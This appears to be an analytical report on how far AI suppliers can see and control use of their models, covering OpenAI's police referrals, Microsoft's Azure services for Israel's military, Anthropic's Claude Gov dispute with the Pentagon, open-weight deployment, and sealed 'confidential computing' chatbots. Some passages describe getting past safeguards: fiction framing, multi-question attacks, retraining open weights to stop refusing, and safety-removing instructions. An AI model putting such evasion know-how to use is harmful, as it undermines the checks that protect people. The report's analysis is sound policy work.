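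A therapist, however, has professional training, has met the patient, and usually knows who is in danger. OpenAI's reviewers have text from an account, and may not know the user's real name or town, whether there are guns in the house, or whether the text is fiction. The police can find out some of these things, which is a reason to tell them earlier. But because the reviewers know so little, many referrals are likely to be mistaken.

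Mistaken reports can do serious harm. In the illustration, the police would hear about roughly 90 harmless people a week, or nearly 5,000 a year. Most might only get an awkward visit, but armed officers at the door can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and a police record may remain after the misunderstanding is cleared up. OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not reporting self-harm, and no police force could check on a million people a week anyway.

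People may also stop confiding in ChatGPT if they think it could report them. Many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned conversations and might call the police, Al-Sibai reported for Futurism. Their anger doesn't show that people in trouble stopped asking for help, and it would be difficult to measure how many did, since they would no longer be writing to ChatGPT. But if even one in a hundred of the estimated 1.2 million people kept their thoughts to themselves, 12,000 a week would miss whatever help ChatGPT might have given them, such as a crisis line's number.

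OpenAI faces legal risk both for reviewing private chats and for failing to act on them. In September 2026, British Columbia sued it for failing to act on what its reviewers had read. The same month, two users filed a proposed class action because outside companies' staff read private chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Jung describes a similar bind under Korean law, where a company may be accused of negligence if it stays silent and of breaching privacy if it reports. If courts hold a company that looks for danger more responsible than one that never looks, as he warns they may, companies would have a reason to stop looking.

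Jung focuses on how a company decides what to do after it sees a warning. The company should settle in advance who decides and how they weigh a threat's specificity, target and timing, and it should keep a record that nobody can change later. With such a record, a court could judge the decision on what the reviewers knew in June 2025, without having to choose between staff members' memories. The record would also protect a company whose reasonable decision turned out to be wrong.

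A company can also take steps between banning a user and calling the police. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and may alert the parents to signs of acute distress. In April it announced a similar option for adults, who can name a trusted contact. On 9 December OpenAI introduced warnings inside chats and temporary account pauses, which it developed with Moonshot, a violence-prevention organisation unrelated to the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI.

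These measures need much less evidence than a referral, because a mistaken warning wastes only a few seconds of a crime writer's time. They could also reach people who are still months from acting. But a dangerous user who gets a warning learns that somebody has noticed, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter responded to a ban by using another account.

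## Military customers and the limits of a supplier's view

OpenAI's staff had read some of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations months before she killed anyone. Companies that sell AI to armed forces often can't read any conversations, because the customer runs the software itself, the work is secret, or the supplier has promised not to look. These companies can still set rules for how the customer may use the product, but they can't necessarily see or stop a breach.

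### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In early 2025 some of Microsoft's employees protested over reports that the Israeli military used the company's technology to target civilians in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) replied on 15 May that it had found no evidence of anyone using its AI or its cloud platform, Azure, to target or harm people in the conflict. Its internal review and another by an outside firm it hired included interviews with dozens of employees and an assessment of documents.

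Microsoft also said that the reviews did not cover how customers use its software on their own servers, or the cloud services that Israel's defence ministry bought from other companies, because it couldn't see either. According to Fortune, it did not answer when asked whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military. eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?* reported that a group of current and former employees accused the company of contradicting itself by denying harm while admitting that it didn't know how its technology was used. A finding of "no evidence" is weak if nobody could check the systems where the evidence would be. But some of the ministry's work ran on Azure, and Microsoft had records of that work.

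On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets published an investigation of Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that the unit had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, none of whom they named. The documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

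Microsoft said it had not known that anyone was using its services to collect civilians' calls. Nine days after the article, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, because the Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations". On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry.

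The lawyers worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, without anyone opening the ministry's files. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company doesn't read customers' content in this kind of investigation. The records showed that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands, as the Guardian had reported, and that it was also using AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

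The storage records belonged to Microsoft, so in principle it could have found them in May. It has not explained why it didn't. The most likely reason is that the reviewers were asking a general question about harm in Gaza and had little to search for until the article named a military unit, a type of data and a country.

The evidence for the Guardian's claims varies in strength. Leaked documents and Microsoft's own findings support the claim about storage in the Netherlands. After publication, an Israeli military spokesperson denied that Microsoft had worked with the military on storing or processing data, but that denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's findings. The claim that the files were intercepted calls rests on the interviews, though Microsoft took it seriously enough to cut off a valuable customer. Three unnamed intelligence sources said the unit had used the calls to plan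 air strikes, which Microsoft has not confirmed.

Disabling the services may have had little effect on the surveillance. Davies and Abraham (2025), Guardian reporters, wrote in *Israel/OPT* that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of their first article, about six weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told them that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the reporters. Microsoft kept its other business with the military.

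Executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary may have known more than headquarters did. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that they could easily have guessed what the files were, since the unit had told them that the files were audio and that its own servers were full. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft investigated whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026.

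Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which appeared about a month later, doesn't mention that departure. It announces an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns and stricter checks before the company signs national security contracts. Both measures fit what went wrong, because Microsoft still won't read the customer's files and so needs to ask better questions before a sale and hear from the engineers who work with the customer afterwards.

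### Claude on classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the uses. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and the Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms.

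Anthropic's lawsuits against the government have made public an unusual amount about how the company supplies models to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. Anthropic delivers a model, and the department and its cloud companies test it before using it. After that, Anthropic can't read the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department also tests.

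Anthropic's commercial models have safeguards that detect harmful requests and sometimes block them. Claude Gov has a more limited safeguard, which gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything. Somebody inside the government could perhaps look up the riskiest prompts, but Anthropic, which wrote the rules, can't see the scores.

Those rules are looser than the ones for ordinary customers. They allow offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. They have always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called them "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

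Anthropic had reason to stress how little it could see or control, because the government was arguing that the company might sabotage military systems. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told an appeals court it had no visibility and no "kill switch". But the government offered no evidence against this, and it dropped its earlier claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, so Anthropic's account of what it can't see is better supported than most such statements by AI companies.

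### A question about Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 US special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Scientific American, the Wall Street Journal reported in February that they had used Claude through Palantir, a defence contractor that works with Anthropic. Two unnamed sources told Axios the same (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) noted that Claude's exact role was unclear. It could have been anything from summarising documents to helping plan the raid.

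Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the company couldn't comment on whether anyone had used Claude in a specific operation. The spokesperson said all uses had to comply with Anthropic's policies and that the company worked closely with its partners "to ensure compliance". Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, so compliance depended on what those partners knew and were willing to tell it.

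An Anthropic executive does seem to have asked Palantir about the raid. What the executive said is disputed:

- An unnamed official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid.
- Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said in a court declaration that the executive had questioned whether the use was proper.
- Anthropic suggested to the appeals court that there had been a misunderstanding.

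The California court found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael also did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in Venezuela. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to it, and Michael wrote that the contract clearly permitted it. So neither side alleges that anyone broke Anthropic's rules there.

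The question itself alarmed the department. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. But a supplier that can't see prompts or logs has few other ways to check whether a customer is following a usage limit, and if the customer treats such questions as a threat, the supplier will either stop asking or lose the customer.

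### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The contract talks had begun before the raid. In autumn 2025 the department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its usage limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and Anthropic could still want to prevent it.

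In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an unnamed official objected that both bans left too much grey area, and said the department could not negotiate each use with Anthropic or risk Claude blocking one unexpectedly. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a ban. He treated this as a demand for a role in approving operations. The judge in California, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits.

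The dispute moved quickly after that:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in all the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces that the company is a "supply chain risk" |
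| 4 March | Anthropic receives the formal designation. The same day, Michael emails Amodei that they are "very close" to a deal |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, DC |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the measures |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation in its case |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
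| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the government by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The two courts applied different laws. The law in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The appeals court applied a 2018 law that covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product to deny its use. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that good intentions don't matter under the 2018 law's definition. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

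The judges disagreed about the government's motive. Judge Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed out that officials had kept negotiating after calling the company a threat, and later discussed working with it on its Mythos model. The appeals court concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that officials considered essential.

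The appeals court also answered Anthropic's argument that it could not change a deployed model. The court reasoned that the department will need new versions, since it cannot use systems "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic decides how to train each one. Training can prevent a use without any monitoring, so the worry is realistic in that respect. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the department tests each new model before using it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained in its record why those tests would miss a hidden change.

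Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*. Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

### What other suppliers accept

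Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department's many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto. His January order applied to all the department's contracts for AI services, so it would also cover those with OpenAI and Google. Under such a clause, the supplier can hold the department to the law but has no contractual right to forbid a lawful use.

OpenAI reached a deal with the military after the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. In an internal memo published by The Information and quoted in the California ruling, Amodei called a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost the government's business, so his opinion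 is weak evidence of what the safety layer does.

The value of any such layer depends on practical details. The supplier can change or withdraw a model that runs on its cloud, but a copy on the department's network may be as inaccessible to the supplier as Claude Gov is to Anthropic. A filter can block some uses even if nobody at the supplier is watching, but only if it can recognise them from the request and the customer can't switch it off. Employees with security clearance could look for breaches if the contract let them read prompts. If it only let them fix technical faults, they would have little more information than Anthropic had.

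Server location has also mattered for Google in Israel. According to The Decoder, Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres there under a government programme called Nimbus, which was meant to keep official data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. That arrangement makes outside scrutiny harder, regardless of the companies' usage rules.

Separating the three powers shows how differently these suppliers are placed:

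| Arrangement | Power to set a rule | Power to see a breach | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli defence ministry on Azure | Yes, in Microsoft's terms of service | Partial: Microsoft checks its business records but not the content | Yes, by disabling services, though the customer can move its data first |
| Microsoft software on the ministry's own servers | Yes, under the same terms | No | Microsoft has described none |
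| Claude Gov before the dispute | Yes, including bans on some lawful uses | No | None over a deployed model; Anthropic could decline to supply the next one |
| A contract for "any lawful use" | No, beyond what the law already forbids | Only if the contract gives the supplier access | Only if the supplier controls the model or a filter |

Microsoft was in the strongest position because it ran the service. It could technically have looked at the content, but it chose to keep its promise of privacy. Anthropic had stricter rules but was the least able to enforce them.

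### Whether suppliers should supervise

The government's case is mainly about authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, not to a technology company (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain a department, but none of them chose Anthropic's executives. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military can't plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

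Amodei accepts part of this. In his February statement he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He wanted a limit agreed in advance, which is less intrusive than supervision. A commander would know before an operation began what the contract ruled out.

The argument about authority is also weaker for weapons than for surveillance. Manufacturers routinely tell customers what a product can't safely do, and Anthropic knows more than the department about how Claude fails. Whether surveillance law has kept up with AI is a political question, which an elected government has a better claim to decide. But a government is a poor judge of its own surveillance, which is why people want outside limits on it.

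Opponents of unrestricted use have a different problem, because they must rely on the department's promise to observe any limit that nobody outside it can check. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, described the feud as a test of whether responsible deployment is possible or "merely aspirational". If the department had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans in 2025, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from press reports, if at all.

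A promise can still be useful when the supplier can't check that it is kept. Officials and their lawyers generally try to keep to contracts, and a written ban gives an employee who sees a breach something definite to report. Microsoft's terms didn't keep Unit 8200's data off Azure, but they gave the company grounds to cut the unit off after the Guardian published its report. The department also fought hard to remove two bans that Anthropic couldn't enforce, which suggests that it expected them to have some effect.

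An "all lawful uses" standard also requires someone to decide whether a secret use was lawful. Without the supplier, that leaves people inside the government, such as inspectors general, congressional committees and judges, who could use existing records. For example, a cleared inspector could read a sample of Claude Gov's highest-scoring prompts and tell Anthropic only how many broke the agreed limits. This would give the company some evidence without involving it in operations.

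A single prompt might be enough to reveal a breach of the ban on Claude choosing targets without a person involved. Breaches of the ban on mass surveillance are harder to recognise from prompts, because a request to translate one intercepted call looks the same whether the agency is listening to one suspect or to a whole population. The difference is the volume, which an inspector could measure from request counts or storage bills without reading any of the calls.

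## Open-weight models and services built so that the operator cannot read them

Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts, but it knew who the customer was and had agreed terms with it. The developer of an open-weight model often doesn't know who its users are, because anyone can copy the published weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and run the model.

Suppose Ellen Marsh's nephew installs one of these models on the bakery's laptop. When she asks it to reword a letter, a program on the laptop loads the weights and does all the arithmetic there, without needing an internet connection. Her question never reaches a server, so the developer has nothing to log.

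Websites that distribute weights can count downloads, but the count can be far above or far below the number of users. A hospital might download a model once and run it for 10,000 staff, while a programmer's automated tests might download it every night and ask it one question. People also copy the files between machines, compress them, retrain them and republish them under new names. According to *Silent Brothers*, a report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, the weights can end up in systems "the releasing lab will never observe".

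### OpenRouter's records

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, so somebody has a record of that use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses records from OpenRouter, which forwards requests to hundreds of models, to study more than 100 trillion tokens, focusing on the 13 months to November 2025. Its authors work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

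The OpenRouter data contained metadata but no prompts or answers. It included the time of each request, the model, the number of tokens in and out, whether the model called a tool, and the customer's billing country. This is good evidence of how much people used each model through OpenRouter, but not of what they used it for.

For that, the study used labels that OpenRouter had produced by running one of Google's text classifiers on about 0.25 per cent of prompts, all from customers who had agreed to the analysis in return for lower prices. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters, or about 250 tokens of English, while the average prompt had grown to more than 6,000 tokens. Those characters may be an operator's standing instructions. If they tell the model to play a pirate captain, the classifier might label the prompt "roleplay" even when the user wants help with algebra.

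Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. The share of weekly tokens handled by Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. Roleplay, a category that includes interactive stories, games and sexual content, made up about 52 per cent of open-weight tokens, and programming 15 to 20 per cent. The study suggests that people choose open-weight models for roleplay because they have fewer content filters. That is plausible, but metadata can't show why anyone chose a model.

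Counting tokens also gives long conversations extra weight. Suppose each message and its reply add 200 tokens to a story. Each request repeats the earlier turns, so the model processes about 200 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* turns. A 100-turn story comes to about a million tokens, as many as 5,000 single questions with their answers. Most of the analysis also excludes prompts that fitted no category, so the 52 per cent may be a share of the labelled tokens only.

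OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either. Someone who only wants Claude can buy it from Anthropic, so OpenRouter is more useful to people who switch between models, which probably raises the open-weight share. The discount for sharing data is likely to attract more hobbyists than hospitals, which may raise the share of roleplay. Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter a representative view of large-scale use, but they acknowledge that their data excludes business use and models on people's own machines. For example, small models lost share on OpenRouter, but their total use may have grown because people often run them on their own machines.

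The study is good evidence that roleplay is a major use of hosted open-weight models, but the 52 per cent figure doesn't measure roleplay's share of all open-weight use.

### Scanning for models on private machines

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on your own computer. SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, scanned for 293 days and found 175,108 machines in 130 countries that would answer an outsider's request to Ollama. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30 per cent of them were in China.

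By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. If the bakery's laptop uses that setting, a scanner gets no reply, just as if Ollama weren't installed. A machine can appear in the results only after its owner changes the setting, on purpose or by mistake. The scan therefore can't show how many private installations exist. The total would be about 1.75 million if owners expose one in ten installations, and about 175 million if they expose one in a thousand. The scan also didn't look for other programs that can run these models.

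SentinelLABS saw 36 per cent of the exposed machines only once, while about 23,000 machines that stayed reachable produced roughly three-quarters of the 7.23 million observations. If the researchers identified machines by internet address, they may have counted a home computer more than once when its address changed.

The scan showed which models a machine offered and sometimes its standing instructions, but not what anyone asked the models. Nearly half the machines listed the ability to call tools. At least 201 used a standard set of instructions meant to remove the model's safety limits, and the true number may be higher because the instructions on many machines were not visible. A spammer who finds an open machine can use it for free, without an account that could be banned. The machine's owner pays for the electricity, and the model's developer does not find out about the use.

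### One question in a sealed machine

A company can also run a model on its own servers without being able to read the conversations. The servers still have to decrypt each user's question because a large model won't fit on a phone, whereas messages between two people can stay encrypted from one phone to the other.

Apple, Google and Meta use confidential computing for this, and OpenAI may use it in its system for businesses. The server decrypts the question only inside a trusted execution environment, the part of the machine that the hardware seals off. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes the steps. Suppose Ellen uses Incognito Chat, the private version of Meta's chatbot, to ask whether she could lose the house because of the bakery's debts.

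1. Her phone obtains an anonymous credential. This proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing whose.
2. The phone contacts Meta through another company's relay. The relay knows her internet address but can't read what she sends, and Meta receives the encrypted data without the address.
3. Meta's system chooses a server without knowing who she is. The server's processor calculates a hash of the software in the sealed environment and signs it with a key derived from a secret built into the chip. The phone compares this with a public log of approved software, which Cloudflare keeps. If they don't match, the phone sends nothing. This check is the remote attestation.
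4. The phone and the sealed environment agree on a temporary key. The phone encrypts the question with it, and only the sealed environment can decrypt it.
5. The model writes an answer, which goes back to the phone in encrypted form.
6. The sealed environment has no permanent storage, so it loses the question and answer after the session. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system whose servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote access for engineers, even during an emergency. The user's phone encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, so an attacker who took over one server could read few requests and couldn't direct a particular user's requests to it.

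A customer with zero data retention has to trust the company's word, and Dragos's planted secrets showed that some companies broke it. With attestation, the phone can check the software before sending anything. But attestation proves only which program is running, and an approved program can still have flaws. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system before launch, eight of them serious. One would have let an attacker who controlled the server feed the sealed environment false information about its hardware and then read its memory. Meta fixed all eight. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that any input the attestation doesn't measure can become a vulnerability.

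The hardware has weaknesses too. Meta acknowledges that the graphics processors that run its models don't encrypt their own memory, and that the links between them may carry data unencrypted. For protection, it relies partly on the speed of those links and the lack of commercial equipment to tap them. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports the technology, says that the list of known vulnerabilities grows every year and that the systems for checking attestations don't work at scale.

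The security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of Meta's public log in May 2026 and reported that 30 had never moved past their starting state and ten had not been set up at all, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). This suggests that outsiders couldn't yet check Meta's promise as easily as Meta had implied, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

If the chatbot searches the web on Ellen's behalf, it also has to send the search terms out of the sealed environment to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach her identity to them, and she can turn searching off, but so few people would search for advice on closing an indebted bakery in Whitby that the terms alone could identify her.

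### What people could use by late 2026

| Service | What it handles | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the device | In use on Apple's servers. An extension to Google's cloud began with a preview in summer 2026 |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Some features of Pixel 10 phones, such as summaries of recordings | In use since November 2025 |
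| Meta's Private Processing | Message summaries and writing help in WhatsApp; Incognito Chat | Summaries and writing help in use since 2025. Incognito Chat still reaching users in August 2026 |
| Confer | General conversation with a chatbot | Open to registered users since January 2026 |

Incognito Chat and Confer matter most here, because people can ask them anything. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announced Incognito Chat on 13 May, with a rollout "over the coming months". TechRepublic found that Meta's page still had that wording on 19 August, so some users probably didn't have Incognito Chat yet. Confer comes from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the private messaging service Signal. Its users' keys stay on their own devices, according to heise online's *Confer*. Marlinspike has also agreed to build Confer's technology into Meta AI, according to Muffett's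 *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*.

Apple's and Google's systems mostly support particular phone features. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension that runs on Google's servers with Nvidia's processors, while Apple keeps control of the software. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during the preview, so early users had less protection than the full design provides. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its system, as NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) explains. According to the news aggregator Particle News, the reviewers found a timing weakness in the relay that hides users' addresses, and Google was working to fix it.

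Businesses can buy something similar. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a service that lets a company verify the sealed environment before sending it any data.

### Safety checks without readable logs

Meta trained the model behind Incognito Chat to refuse requests such as how to build a bomb, and that training still applies when Meta cannot read the chats. Good Morning America reported that Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters the chatbot would steer people towards helpful information, then refuse, and eventually stop responding.

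A user can sometimes get around a model's training to refuse by presenting a harmful plan as fiction or approaching it through many harmless-looking questions. When a trick like this works, nobody at Meta finds out, so Meta can't use the conversation to train the next model to resist it. This training is an even weaker safeguard in an open-weight model, because users can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

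Meta also runs classifiers inside the sealed environment. They check the conversation and can block the model's answer, but their results also stay inside. Meta even conceals how much data passes between the model and the classifiers, because someone might be able to work out a result from it. A classifier therefore can't send a case to a reviewer or alert a possible victim.

Christakis and Swire note that users who keep trying to get around the safeguards can be temporarily blocked. But the server keeps no record of a session after it ends, so a blocked user can probably start again unless the app keeps its own count of attempts. The server also can't compare sessions, so it won't detect attacks spread over several. Anthropic's and OpenAI's business systems can alert a customer's security staff, but here the only person to alert is the user, who may be the attacker.

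Mistakes in the classifiers are also harder to find. Anthropic found some mistakes in its own classifiers by analysing real conversations. Meta can test its classifiers on invented or public conversations, but those may differ from what people type when they believe nobody can see it.

Checks can also run on the user's phone. In August, Meta (2026) described Scam Alert, a WhatsApp feature then in a limited test. Users who turn it on download a small model that examines messages from people outside their contacts and warns of likely scams. They can then block or report the sender, or mark the chat as trusted. Meta gets approximate totals of warnings and responses, after a sealed server has combined many users' counts and added random noise, but doesn't learn that a particular user received a warning.

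These totals can mislead. A victim who completely believes the scammer will mark the chat as trusted, which looks like a false alarm in the data. A scam that the model misses produces no warning, so it isn't counted. Scam Alert is designed to protect its user from other people. A similar check on what users ask a chatbot would do little to stop a fraudster, who could turn it off or, if Meta made it compulsory, use a different app.

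Users can also report a conversation, which sends that exchange to Meta in readable form. This works well when an answer is wrong or offensive. But someone who got useful help with a crime has no reason to report it, and a person in a mental health crisis may not recognise that the chatbot is making things worse. There is also no recipient to report a threat that a user types to a chatbot, as there would be in an ordinary WhatsApp conversation.

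### Privacy against evidence

eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* quotes Cathcart telling the BBC that many people want answers to personal questions but feel uncomfortable giving a company the information. Ellen might not ask about losing her house if she thought a reviewer could read the question. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the design also limits what Meta can earn from a conversation or hand over later. If OpenAI had run ChatGPT this way in 2025, it would have had no deleted chats to preserve when a court ordered it to keep them.

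If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used a service like Incognito Chat, no alert would have reached OpenAI's reviewers, and the company would have had no record of her conversations to give the police afterwards. The families suing OpenAI would have had little chance of learning whether the chatbot had encouraged her, unless she had kept copies. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that questions to an AI should stay private, but he also saw a risk that nobody would be accountable for its answers.

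Christakis and Swire expect this to affect the law too. Recent lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew or should have known, and a company that can't read its users' chats knows less. Plaintiffs could still argue that the company should have foreseen the danger when it designed the model and its classifiers. A court could examine those design choices, but without the conversation it would struggle to decide whether a particular answer had contributed to a death. A company may therefore have a legal reason, as well as a privacy reason, to build a chatbot whose conversations it can't read.

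Swire has long argued that police exaggerate how much encryption hinders them, because they can still use location records, data from devices and cloud backups. In the Tumbler Ridge case, prosecutors are relying on alleged messages on Discord. But such evidence is most useful once the police know whom to investigate, and before an attack, a flagged conversation may give them a reason to look.

A service that its operator cannot read loses the safety benefit of monitoring, and OpenAI's count of referrals to police doesn't show how large that benefit is. If very few referrals led police to a real danger, making a chatbot unreadable sacrifices little safety and gives many harmless people privacy, but the loss is much harder to accept if referrals prevented even one attack like Tumbler Ridge.

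Someone who wants to avoid all logging can already run an open-weight model at home, but usually only a fairly small one. Models in the SentinelLABS scan most commonly had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and many were compressed to run on ordinary hardware. A sealed service can offer a much more capable model with just as little risk that a reviewer will see the conversation. Sealing is therefore easier to defend for a chatbot that answers questions about debt than for a model that can break into a bank's computers.

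A company could also build a sealed service that lets some information out. Its software might release a conversation when a classifier detects an explicit threat, and researchers could inspect that rule through the public log. But then the company couldn't promise that nobody would read a chat, and its reviewers would face many false alarms, as OpenAI's do. The company could keep that promise by releasing only totals with noise added, as Meta does for Scam Alert. Those totals could show that classifiers had started blocking twice as many requests about weapons, but not who sent them or whether anyone meant harm.
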